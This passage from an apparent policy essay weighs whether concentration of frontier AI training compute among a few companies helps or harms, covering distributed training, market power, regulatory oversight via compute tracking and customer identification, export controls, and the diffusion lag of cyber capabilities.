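Small data centres could do it more easily. Over a 10 Gbps connection, the exchange takes 27 minutes, or under 3 if the sites compress the data tenfold. Sixteen sites with 1,000 H100e each could then complete a training run of roughly 10^26 FLOP in about six months, perhaps with some loss of efficiency.

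This could increase the number of organisations that train models at a fixed level, and it would make such runs harder for a government to notice. It does very little for the largest runs, because sixteen million H100e is a huge number of chips wherever they are, and their owners would have to give up other customers for six months.

### Whether concentration is dangerous or useful

If three or four companies train the most capable models, a few executives will decide what those models can do, who may use them and how much risk to take in building them. Everyone else will have little influence unless governments step in. The companies will also gain market power. US antitrust agencies worry about highly concentrated markets because companies with few competitors can raise prices or offer worse products. Customers who build their business on one of these few models would be in a weak position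 if its developer changed the terms or became their competitor.

Concentrated ownership makes this worse because most hyperscalers have their own labs. A new developer that wants to compete with Google, Microsoft or Amazon may have to rent compute from one of them. So far, competition among owners for tenants has helped developers, and Anthropic and OpenAI grew quickly because several owners wanted their business. Four owners willing to rent out compute may be enough to prevent any one of them from deciding which developers succeed.

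The main counterargument is that a small number of companies is easier to oversee. Epoch AI points out that a rule for every model above 10^26 FLOP will cover hundreds of models by 2030, so regulators will need either many more staff or a higher threshold. A rule for only the largest runs would cover a handful of companies.

Those runs would also be hard to hide, because sixteen million H100e would draw about 4.4 gigawatts. Epoch AI already uses satellite images and building permits to track 86 data centres with an estimated 44% of the world's AI compute. ChinaTalk recommends that the US government require cloud companies to identify their customers, which is much more practical when a few companies rent out most of the chips, though it acknowledges that the rule could intrude on customers' privacy.

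Some of the disagreement is about who ends up with the compute. The Council on Foreign Relations sees it as a benefit that most compute is in the United States, and wants to keep export controls because they preserve the American lead. People in countries with very little compute have good reason to disagree, since they would depend on systems controlled by companies they can't regulate and officials they can't vote for.

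How much the concentration of frontier training improves safety depends on where the danger comes from. If it comes from abilities that only the very largest training runs produce, supervising three or four companies covers most of it, at least for a while. If models somewhat behind the frontier are already dangerous, supervising those companies only delays their spread. For cyber capabilities, the delay is currently 6–7 months, after which anyone can download a model about as capable as the one regulators were supervising.
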